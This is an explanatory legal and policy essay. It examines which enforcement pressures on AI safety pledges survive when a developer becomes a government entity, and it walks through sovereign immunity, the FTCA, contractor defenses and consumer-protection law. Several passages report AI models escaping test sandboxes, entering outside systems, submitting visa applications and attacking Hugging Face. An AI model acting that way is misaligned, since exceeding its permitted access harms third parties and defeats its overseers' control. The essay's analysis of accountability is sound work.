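# Which enforcement pressures on AI safety pledges lapse when a developer becomes a government entity

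## What gives a company's safety pledge force, and what a state takeover could mean

An AI safety pledge is a developer's public promise about how it will test, secure, limit or disclose its AI models. The largest developers have made many such promises since 2023, to governments, at international summits and on their own websites. Most are voluntary, and their force comes largely from people outside management, who can sue, report, publish, sell their shares or take their business elsewhere. If a state took over a private developer, only some of that pressure would survive, and which parts did would depend mostly on law that has little to do with AI.

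### What the developers have promised

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* begins with a promise to test systems for security before release, in-house and with outside experts. Eight more companies made much the same promise in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

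Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) count eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Besides testing, the companies undertook to share information about risks, to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which anyone can copy to get the model itself), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to publish what their models can and cannot do. The rest concern watermarks, research on social harms and the use of AI on large public problems. The scope was narrow, since the July version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the first announcement that nobody had settled who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

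At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their core is the safety framework, a published document that sets out what risks a developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The promises are typically conditional. For example, if a model turns out to be able to help a novice build a biological weapon, the company will add certain safeguards before releasing it. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Companies write these documents themselves and can rewrite them, so an outsider who wants to hold a developer to its framework first has to check which version was in force.

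Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

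Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). According to *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News), it is not legally enforceable, though its text leaves room for later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

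The pledge now has deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. No deadline applies to the auditors' work.

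### Where the force comes from

Hardly any of a company's safety pledge is a contract with the public. In American law, a promise normally becomes enforceable when the other party gives something in exchange for it or foreseeably relies on it to their detriment. Someone who reads a safety framework on a website has usually done neither. However, a developer that writes its testing practices into a customer agreement is bound to that customer to follow them, and Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Wang and colleagues observe that breaking the other commitments carries no penalty and that often nobody monitors compliance. A company that breaks them therefore faces consequences only if outsiders impose them.

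An enforcement lever is a way to hold a developer to its safety pledge. It requires someone entitled to act, grounds for acting, information about the breach, and a sanction that hurts the developer.

One example is a pledge to test dangerous models only in isolated, monitored environments. The wording is a composite, but the accord's signatories made a similar pledge to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In this example, a model under test gets onto the internet and into a stranger's computers.

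The owner of those computers, a shareholder or a state government might be entitled to act, each on different grounds. (The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after an incident of this kind.) The owner can complain of the intrusion whether or not the developer ever promised anything. An official who alleges deception needs the promise, because the wrong is the mismatch between what the company told people and what it did.

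Information is the hardest element to obtain, because outsiders cannot see into a test environment. They learned of the cases that became public in 2026 from the company, from someone the model had reached, or from the press. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation and entered other organizations' systems, according to Mascellino. Meta disclosed that a model had breached another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, after an outside testing firm misconfigured the setup; Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, counted Meta as the third large developer to make such an admission. A State Department spokesman disclosed another Anthropic incident, in which a model under test submitted visa applications, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The New York Times revealed that OpenAI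 executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, Basu notes.

Finally, the sanction has to exceed what a developer saves by skipping careful testing. Proper isolation slows researchers down and takes engineers away from other work. If the fine is smaller than that saving, the developer comes out ahead by skipping the isolation and paying the fine.

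Enforcement depends on all four elements. An attorney general with a perfect statute and ample funding can do nothing about a breach that stays secret, and a widely reported breach changes little if nobody can impose consequences on the operator. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a similar test from the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, which requires that outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. The four-element version splits the second condition into a person who can demand the justification and a ground for demanding it. This distinction is useful because a takeover can remove one and leave the other. For example, a rule against deceptive statements may remain in force after everyone has lost the right to sue the speaker.

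Five groups of levers bear on a pledge like this one:

- consumer-protection enforcement against deceptive statements;
- laws that make developers publish safety frameworks and follow them;
- pressure from shareholders, investors and boards;
- legal protection for employees who report danger;
- press scrutiny and commercial reputation.

### How well companies keep their pledges now

A state takeover would remove less if the pressure on companies to keep their pledges is already weak, so their current record matters. The best systematic evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded from the original text, which made 480 decisions. They used only material that the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis.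 Two researchers scored every indicator separately for each company. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13.3%. Five of the six companies behind the 2026 accord had signed in 2023: Meta (66.7%), Nvidia (50.0%) and three of the companies above. The sixth, xAI, had not signed in 2023, so it has no score.

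Wang and colleagues measured something closer to the third element of a lever, the information available to outsiders, so their figures shouldn't be read as rates of compliance. A zero means that the scorers found no adequate public document, but only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company could guard its weights very well and still score zero because it didn't disclose how. Scores can also overstate compliance. Several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they make no models that produce either.

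Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since buyers want to know what a product can do. But 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, showed nothing on the security of model weights and scored zero. The paper gives the average score for that commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, and only the lower figure can be right. With three indicators and 16 companies, 48 points were available. The five companies that scored above zero got at most two points each, so the total cannot exceed 10, or about 21%.

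None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company isolates its tests. The direct evidence on the running pledge is the incidents, and three of the six companies that signed the accord had disclosed at least one before they signed. Outsiders don't know how many tests ran without trouble, so they can't calculate a failure rate. But the incidents do show that leading developers break the pledge, sometimes through a contractor's mistake, and that outsiders have often depended on the developer to tell them.

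How much outsiders can check now therefore varies from pledge to pledge. If no outsider can tell whether a company protects its weights, a takeover that made weight security secret would deprive the public of little information. The public would lose much more if a takeover ended disclosures that developers now make regularly, such as those on capabilities.

### How live a takeover is in December 2026

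The US government runs none of the leading AI developers, but it has become an important customer and has begun to direct some of what they do. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed an executive order under which the government may vet the most advanced models for national-security risks for up to a month before release, though participation is voluntary (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A national security memorandum followed on June 6. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the order and memorandum as a turn toward a "more cautious, custodial stance" after the government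 had given the companies a relatively free hand.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, describes these events and concludes that the administration has in effect created a licensing system, although the June 2 order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Nolan reported in August that the government also kept the framework for its model reviews private, which annoyed smaller developers.

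In October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). In its first action, prompted by the visa incident, the task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

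Government ownership of AI developers is still almost entirely at the discussion stage. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) lists the main developments as of July. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, and had proposed a public wealth fund through which citizens would share in AI's returns. India's government might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. The stake the US government has already taken is in Intel, a chipmaker.

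Some people have forecast outright nationalization, including the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, who speculated about it in a well-known essay. Kalash thinks a seizure is unlikely in most democracies but argues that nationalization "has already begun", if the word covers equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes. That definition is too broad for judging enforcement pressures, because a company in which the government owns 5% is still a company, with the same directors, employees and exposure to lawsuits.

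Kalash warns that a state that owns part of a developer may become less willing to investigate it, apply product-liability rules to it or challenge it over competition. The law would stay the same, but the officials who apply it would have a reason not to enforce it. Kalash therefore favors public shareholding without public control. A ring-fenced fund, separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, would hold the shares, with capped or suspended votes and no exemption from liability, antitrust or safety rules.

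President Trump's stated position points away from a takeover. On the day of the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", Rugaber and colleagues reported. But in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll carried by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Neither result shows support for state ownership, though both leave room for a government to do more than it has.

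On this evidence, a full federal takeover looks unlikely in the near future, but the government already directs private developers. The June 12 action took two leading models off the market for nearly three weeks without the government buying any shares. Going further, such as through a conservatorship, a government corporation, or a unit inside a department or intelligence agency, would start to change who is accountable for a broken pledge.

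## Deciding what legal form the state-run developer has

When someone sues a body with ties to the government, American courts ask what kind of legal entity it is and whether Congress has allowed the suit. They don't treat "nationalized" as a legal category. Congress's permission matters because of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. A statute that gives consent is called a waiver, and it usually covers only the claims it lists. Assessing a takeover therefore begins with the developer's legal form, because until that is clear, nobody can tell whether the defendant in a lawsuit would be a company or the United States.

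### A private company under government direction

This form looks the most likely in the near term. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* forecasts a gradual escalation in which the leading developers stay privately owned but, like defense contractors, take on mandatory reporting, classified work and government priority in a crisis. Customers can sue such a company for breach of contract, and strangers can sue it for negligence, under the same law as before. Following government orders shields it from liability only if a legal defense fits the facts.

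The broadest one comes from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry. Under its first title, the president can require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to an August 2026 explanation by the Congressional Research Service. The president can no longer use the Act to seize a company's property, because Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

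A company that obeys an order under the Act is shielded from liability. According to Justia's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* (2019), nobody owes damages or penalties for an act or omission "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

The shield covers only orders under this Act, so it would not have covered Anthropic's compliance with the export-control action of June 2026. The harm must also result from compliance. An order to put a federal project first can explain why another customer's delivery came late, but it is a much weaker explanation for a test environment that someone left open to the internet. But the word "indirectly" lets a developer argue that the government's deadline caused the lapse. The order may not have to be formal. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell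 Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court excused late aircraft deliveries that followed informal government requests to put military work first.

An assessor also has to check the date, because most of the Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress had exempted the shield from the expiry clause, as the Service noted in the previous edition. On October 8 the government announced up to $150 million for refineries under the Act's third title (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), which suggests the Act was still in use. The announcement doesn't prove that the power that matters here, the separate power to give companies orders, was in force.

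Court decisions give contractors two further defenses. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company building dikes on the Missouri River for the federal government washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm, an expected result of the work. The Supreme Court found the company not liable because the government had validly authorized the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

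Companies have argued that the *Yearsley* defense gives them a share of the government's own immunity. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, a February 2026 decision available on FindLaw. GEO ran an immigration detention center under a federal contract, and detainees sued over its work rules, including one that made them clean common areas without pay. A trial judge found that the contract had not required GEO to adopt those rules. GEO wanted to appeal immediately, which it could have done if *Yearsley* had given it immunity. The justices held that sovereign immunity doesn't pass to the government's agents, and that *Yearsley* gives a contractor only a defense on the merits, which it can use to show that it acted lawfully. A contractor that loses the argument before trial has to go through the trial before it can appeal. An AI developer in that position could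 have to hand over documents and answer questions under oath about a test that outsiders otherwise couldn't examine.

The other defense dates from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. Under *Boyle*, a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers. A developer that concealed a known risk from the government would fail the last condition.

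In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court considered how far *Boyle* reaches. An employee of the military contractor Fluor carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016, and an injured soldier, Winston Hencely, sued Fluor for negligent supervision. The Army's own investigation had found Fluor primarily responsible, but a lower court threw out the case, reasoning that state law has no place in wartime combat operations. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three. It held that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing at issue, and that the Army had not told Fluor to leave the bomber unsupervised.

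The majority relied on an example from *Boyle* that applies well to AI. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it, a state can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can comply with both the contract and state law. Most federal AI contracts would have to be far more detailed than that to protect a developer that tested carelessly. But if an agency with lawful authority to do so ordered a developer to remove a particular safeguard, the developer would have a good defense to a suit over the missing safeguard.

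This could change if courts adopt the reasoning in Justice Alito's dissent. He argued that the Constitution gives war powers exclusively to the federal government, and that a trial would invite a jury to second-guess military decisions and lawyers to demand sensitive documents. Those concerns would be at least as serious for a developer whose models run cyber operations. The majority answered that courts have heard tort claims arising from war since 1804, and that Congress can bar such suits, as it did for contractors in the atomic weapons testing program. Under current law, a developer acting under government direction keeps most of its liability until Congress acts.

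A minority state shareholding changes even less. In *Bank of the United States v. Planters' Bank of Georgia* (1824), the Supreme Court held that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company gives up its sovereign character in that company's business. The federal stake in Intel gives the company no immunity, and a 5% stake in OpenAI wouldn't either.

### A company in conservatorship

In a conservatorship, a public agency runs a company and exercises the powers of its shareholders and directors, but the shares continue to exist. The best-known American cases are the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the Federal Housing Finance Agency took over in 2008. No existing statute provides for a conservatorship over an AI developer as such. Congress would have to write one, and the effects of the conservatorship would depend largely on the statute's terms.

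The company can still be sued under ordinary law. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), a federal appeals court held that the takeover had not made Fannie Mae part of the government for constitutional purposes, because the conservator's control was not permanent. But the housing statute bars courts from restraining the conservator in the exercise of its powers and exempts it from fines and penalties. If Congress copied those terms for AI, an injured firm could probably still win damages, but a judge who thought the testing unsafe might have no power to stop it.

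### A government corporation

A government corporation is a legally separate company that the state creates or owns to carry out a public purpose. If Congress charters one as part of the federal government, the corporation has sovereign immunity unless Congress waives that immunity. Congress usually does so through a charter clause that allows the corporation to "sue and be sued". In *FDIC v. Meyer* (1994), the Supreme Court read such a clause broadly and held that an agency with one cannot escape the liability a private enterprise would face in similar circumstances.

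The leading case on the limits of these clauses is the Supreme Court's *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that sells electricity to more than nine million people. Its workers were raising a fallen power line from the Tennessee River when Gary Thacker's boat hit it, seriously injuring him and killing his passenger. The TVA claimed immunity, arguing that its employees had been exercising judgment. The justices unanimously refused to read an exception for such judgment into the clause.

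The justices distinguished between commercial and governmental conduct. When the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) sells power as private companies do, it is as liable as they are. When it does something private parties typically don't do, such as making arrests, it may have immunity, but only if it clearly shows that the suit would gravely interfere with a governmental function. On remand, the appeals court's opinion, available on FindLaw, described commercial conduct as "the kind of thing any power company might do". For an AI corporation, the equivalent would be the kind of thing any AI developer might do, which would include testing a model before selling access to it but not breaking into a foreign army's network.

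However, *Thacker* involved the TVA, which Congress had specifically excluded from the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA), the 1946 statute that governs most injury claims against the federal government. Congress has not excluded most other government corporations. Where the FTCA applies, plaintiffs can bring the tort claims it covers only under that statute, subject to all its exceptions, even if the corporation's charter has a sue-and-be-sued clause. A new AI corporation could therefore have the same clause as the TVA but much less liability. Anyone assessing its liability has to check the charter for both a sue-and-be-sued clause and an exclusion from the FTCA.

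Some government corporations must also obey the Constitution, which generally doesn't bind private companies. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued the passenger railroad Amtrak for refusing to display a political billboard. Congress had declared by statute that Amtrak was not a government agency. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was still part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because Congress had created it by special law to pursue governmental goals and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The declaration still applied to matters within Congress's control, including immunity, so Amtrak could be sued.

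The Court extended the constitutional half of this reasoning in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). Freight railroads had complained that Congress gave a private company, Amtrak, a role in writing performance standards that affected them. The Court held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose too, given how closely the political branches supervised it. An AI corporation on Amtrak's model could therefore count as the government in a user's free-speech claim but as an ordinary company in a stranger's accident suit.

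In 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that New Jersey Transit, a bus and rail company created by the state of New Jersey, could not claim the state's immunity when sued over injuries its buses had caused in New York and Pennsylvania. Howe reported in *Supreme Court rules that New Jersey Transit can be sued* that the company lost because the state had set it up as a separate corporation and was not liable for its debts. The Court ruled this way even though state law called the company an "instrumentality" and the governor could remove board members and veto the board's actions. The Court wrote that it had "never once found" a corporation liable for its own judgments to be an arm of the state, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *NJ Transit Can Be Sued in Other States, Supreme Court Says*.

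That ruling would matter a great deal if a state such as California set up a corporation to run a developer, but it doesn't settle the federal case. A state corporation that is legally separate and liable for its own debts doesn't share the state's immunity, whereas a corporation that Congress charters as a federal entity has immunity until Congress waives it.

### A unit of a department or intelligence agency

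If the developer becomes an office inside a department, it has no separate legal existence for most purposes. Someone it injures has to sue the United States, normally under the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA), and the claim has to pass through several stages.

The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) allows only claims for money damages for personal injury, death, or injury to or loss of property, where a federal employee acting within the scope of the job was negligent or otherwise at fault. The government is liable only if a private person would be liable under the law of the place where the act happened, so state law still supplies the standard of care. Contractors are not employees for this purpose. The Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime.

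The claimant must then file a claim for a specific sum with the agency within two years. The agency has six months to respond. If it refuses, the claimant has six months to sue in federal court, where a judge decides without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. An agency therefore wouldn't face the punitive damages that an angry jury might impose on a company that skipped safety work to save money.

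Finally, the claim must fall outside the statute's exceptions. The discretionary-function exception preserves immunity for choices that involve public-policy judgment. It doesn't apply if a statute, regulation or binding policy specified exactly what the employee had to do, because the employee then had no discretion. Otherwise, courts ask whether the choice was of a kind that policy considerations could influence. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without receiving safety data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead.

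The government's liability for an AI unit's actions therefore depends on how the unit's internal rules are worded. If a binding rule requires staff to disconnect a particular network before each test, an engineer who leaves it connected exposes the government to liability. If the rule requires "appropriate isolation", the government can argue that following it meant weighing safety against speed and cost, which is the sort of judgment the exception protects. An agency that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep its safety rules vague.

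The FTCA also excludes claims arising out of misrepresentation or deceit, whether the false statement was careless or deliberate. This exception matters most for a safety pledge, because people who sue over a broken pledge usually claim that they relied on a false statement. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple paid too much for a house after a federal inspector negligently overvalued it, and the Supreme Court held that they could not recover from the government.

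A tort claim can survive even if the government also made a false statement. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), the Court let a homeowner sue over federal officials' careless supervision of the construction of her house because her claim rested on the supervision and not on anything they had told her. A person injured by an AI unit would likewise have to prove careless testing, and could use the pledge only as evidence of what careful testing requires. Someone whose entire loss came from believing the pledge, such as a customer who chose the model because the agency called it safe, would have no tort claim but might still have a contract claim, which falls under a different waiver.

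### State regulators and foreign courts

State regulation, like injury lawsuits, can also put pressure on a developer, but intergovernmental immunity stands in the way. Under this constitutional rule, states may not regulate the federal government without Congress's clear consent. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the state had fined a postal worker for driving a mail truck without a state license. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Maryland could not make a federal employee pass a state examination before doing federal work.

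Congress must be very clear when it consents to state regulation of federal bodies. Before *Hancock v. Train* (1976), it had told federal facilities to comply with state air-pollution requirements to the same extent as anyone else. Kentucky concluded that they needed state permits. The Court disagreed because Congress had not plainly said so, and Congress amended the statute the following year. Similarly, a federal law requiring a state-run developer to follow state AI rules "like any other developer" might not be clear enough to make it register or file documents with a state.

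Private contractors don't get this protection, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Hencely*. States can regulate contractors on the same terms as other companies, even if this makes federal work more expensive, but can't single them out. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court struck down a state law that made workers' compensation easier to get only for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site. A state safety law for all large AI developers could cover a company under federal direction, but a law aimed only at developers working for the Pentagon would probably fail.

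A state-run developer will also have users and victims abroad. Most countries grant foreign states immunity for sovereign acts but not for commercial ones. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act covers companies in which a foreign state directly owns a majority of the shares, if they were formed under that state's laws. This is one area where ownership does bring immunity. Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose, so a Chinese state company selling AI subscriptions to Americans would be engaged in commerce even if Beijing wanted the revenue for its army.

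Hacking victims have a harder time suing foreign states. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the exception for ordinary torts requires the whole tort to take place in the United States, and the operators had acted abroad. Britain gives state companies less immunity. Under its State Immunity Act, a separate entity is immune only for acts in the exercise of sovereign authority. A US government corporation that sold AI services in London could therefore lose a claim there about its sales, even if it were immune at home.

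### One escaped agent, four defendants

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills in Virginia. Its written procedure requires staff to disconnect the test machines from the internet. An engineer forgets one connection, and the agent escapes into the systems of a logistics firm in Ohio, where it destroys $2 million worth of data and equipment. The firm had allowed the developer's software through its defenses because the developer had published a pledge to isolate all dangerous tests. The firm wants to sue for negligence and deception, and we can assume both claims would succeed against an ordinary private developer.

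If the developer is a private company under federal direction, the firm sues the company. The contractor defenses fail because an order to test hacking skills by Friday specifies a result, like the air conditioner's cooling capacity. They would succeed only if the government had told the company to leave the connection open. The company could also argue under the Defense Production Act that the deadline indirectly caused the mistake, and a court would have to decide whether a rushed engineer's mistake counts as a result of complying with the order. The deception claim is stronger if the company wrote the pledge itself and nobody in government ordered it to leave the pledge on its website. All of this would still hold if the federal government owned shares in the company.

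In a conservatorship, the firm again sues the company for the same $2 million, though it may have to file its claim with the conservator first. If Congress had copied the housing statute, the firm could not get a court order stopping further tests.

The outcome of a suit against the government corporation is harder to predict. If Congress had excluded the corporation from the FTCA and given it a broad sue-and-be-sued clause, the purpose of the test would matter. Any AI developer evaluates an agent before a commercial release, so both claims would go ahead if that was the purpose. If the corporation was preparing the agent for an intelligence service, it could argue that the suit would gravely interfere with a governmental function, though *Thacker* set a high bar for that argument. If Congress had not excluded the corporation from the FTCA, the firm would be in the same position as if it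 were suing an agency.

If the developer is an agency unit, the firm files its claim for $2 million and waits up to six months. Its negligence claim has a fair chance if the procedure was binding rather than guidance, because the procedure was specific and left the engineer no choice. Its deception claim fails. The firm also can't sue the engineer instead, because the United States takes the place of an employee who was acting within the scope of the job.

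The last result would change if an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, as happened to Meta in 2026. The FTCA would not cover that company's mistake, and the firm could sue it under state law. After *Hencely*, having a federal customer would not by itself give the company a defense.

### The forms compared, and some common mistakes

The table shows how well each kind of pressure works on federal developers. "Holds" means the pressure works about as well as it does on a private company.

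| Legal form | Whom the injured firm sues | Negligence claim | Claim over the broken pledge | State regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company under direction | The company | Holds, unless the government directed the harmful act | Holds, with the same exception | Holds, if the rules treat it like other companies |
| Private company with a minority state shareholding | The company | Holds | Holds | Holds |
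| Conservatorship | The company | Weakens: damages likely, court orders doubtful | Weakens in the same way | Weakens, if Congress bars fines |
| Government corporation outside the FTCA | The corporation | Holds for commercial acts, weakens for governmental ones | Same as for negligence | Lapses without Congress's clear consent |
| Government corporation under the FTCA | The United States | Weakens | Lapses | Lapses without Congress's clear consent |
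| Agency unit | The United States | Weakens | Lapses | Lapses without Congress's clear consent |

Government ownership does not by itself make a developer immune, and the size of the government's stake did not decide either of two Supreme Court cases on immunity. During the First World War, the federal government owned every share of the Emergency Fleet Corporation, which it had formed under the ordinary company law of the District of Columbia. When a shipbuilder sued over a yard the corporation had taken, the Court let the suit proceed. The government owned only a fifth of the Second Bank of the United States, yet in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Court held that Maryland could not tax the bank, because Congress had created it to carry out federal functions.

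Being allowed to sue a government entity is also different from having a valid claim against it. In *FDIC v. Meyer*, the Supreme Court agreed with the plaintiff that the agency had no immunity but ruled against him because the Constitution gave him no right to damages from a federal agency. Similarly, a corporation that can be sued may still be beyond state regulators' authority. In *Hancock*, the facilities that did not need Kentucky's permits included power plants of the TVA, which the Court in *Thacker* later held to the standards of a private company.

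Claims from before a takeover survive it and stay with the old company, because the FTCA covers what federal employees do and the engineers were not federal employees then. If the government bought only the models, the data centers and the staff contracts, the company that the injured firm can still sue might have little money left to pay.

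## Testing consumer-protection enforcement

The logistics firm in Ohio had to show a loss before it could sue over the broken pledge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices nationally, and the state attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law, and they can usually act against a deceptive statement without proving that it cost anyone money. Two states used this power against OpenAI in 2026.

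### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement that the FTC adopted in 1983, a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

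Consumer-protection law covers a company's public statements even if the company had no duty to make them. In the late 1990s, few American websites were legally required to publish a privacy policy, but in 1998 the FTC brought a case against the web host GeoCities for misusing personal information in ways its own policy ruled out. A safety framework can create liability in the same way, even if no one gave the developer something in exchange for the promise, as contract law would normally require.

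State law is similar. Florida courts must give great weight to the FTC's reading of section 5 when they apply the state's deception statute. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a practice need only be likely to deceive the public to count as "fraudulent".

Whether a pledge is deceptive depends heavily on its wording. "We test dangerous models only in isolated environments" describes a present practice, so one connected test machine makes it false, whereas "We aim to isolate dangerous tests" is false only if the company had no such aim. A developer can also argue that its statement wasn't material, because someone who pays for help with spreadsheets may not care how the company runs its experiments. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company can offer evidence that they aren't.

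The FTC has a harder case against a developer that promised nothing. It can still allege unfairness, but it has to prove that the practice caused or was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they couldn't reasonably have avoided it, and that the practice's benefits didn't outweigh it. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue a claim that a hotel chain's weak security was unfair, after hackers broke into its systems three times and took payment details from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC also alleged that the chain's privacy policy had deceived customers by overstating its security. If the chain had said nothing about its security, the FTC would have had only the unfairness claim. That claim would be even harder to prove against an AI developer whose test harmed people who had never been its customers.

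The FTC's sanctions for a first offense are also limited. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed its main way of getting refunds for consumers. The FTC usually obtains an order first and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of a 2012 order. State attorneys general can often seek penalties in the first case they bring, so when a developer has broken a pledge only once, most of the enforcement pressure comes from state law.

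### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only days later, from Hugging Face. The agents took roughly 17,600 hostile actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

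In its deception claim, California alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave users and the public two misleading assurances: that it monitored its models robustly, and that it tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) strong enough to hold them. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while experimenting, and that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

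California also alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies. Departing from a private policy isn't deceptive in itself, since nobody outside the company relied on it. But OpenAI had published its safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, and Headwaters Wire reported that the state alleges the company never set up the continuous monitoring the framework describes. That allegation comes close to a direct test of whether a safety framework is enforceable.

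OpenAI may answer that it did monitor its tests. The evaluation nonprofit METR has testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). A court would have to decide whether a reasonable person who heard about constant oversight would have expected it to mean measures like these.

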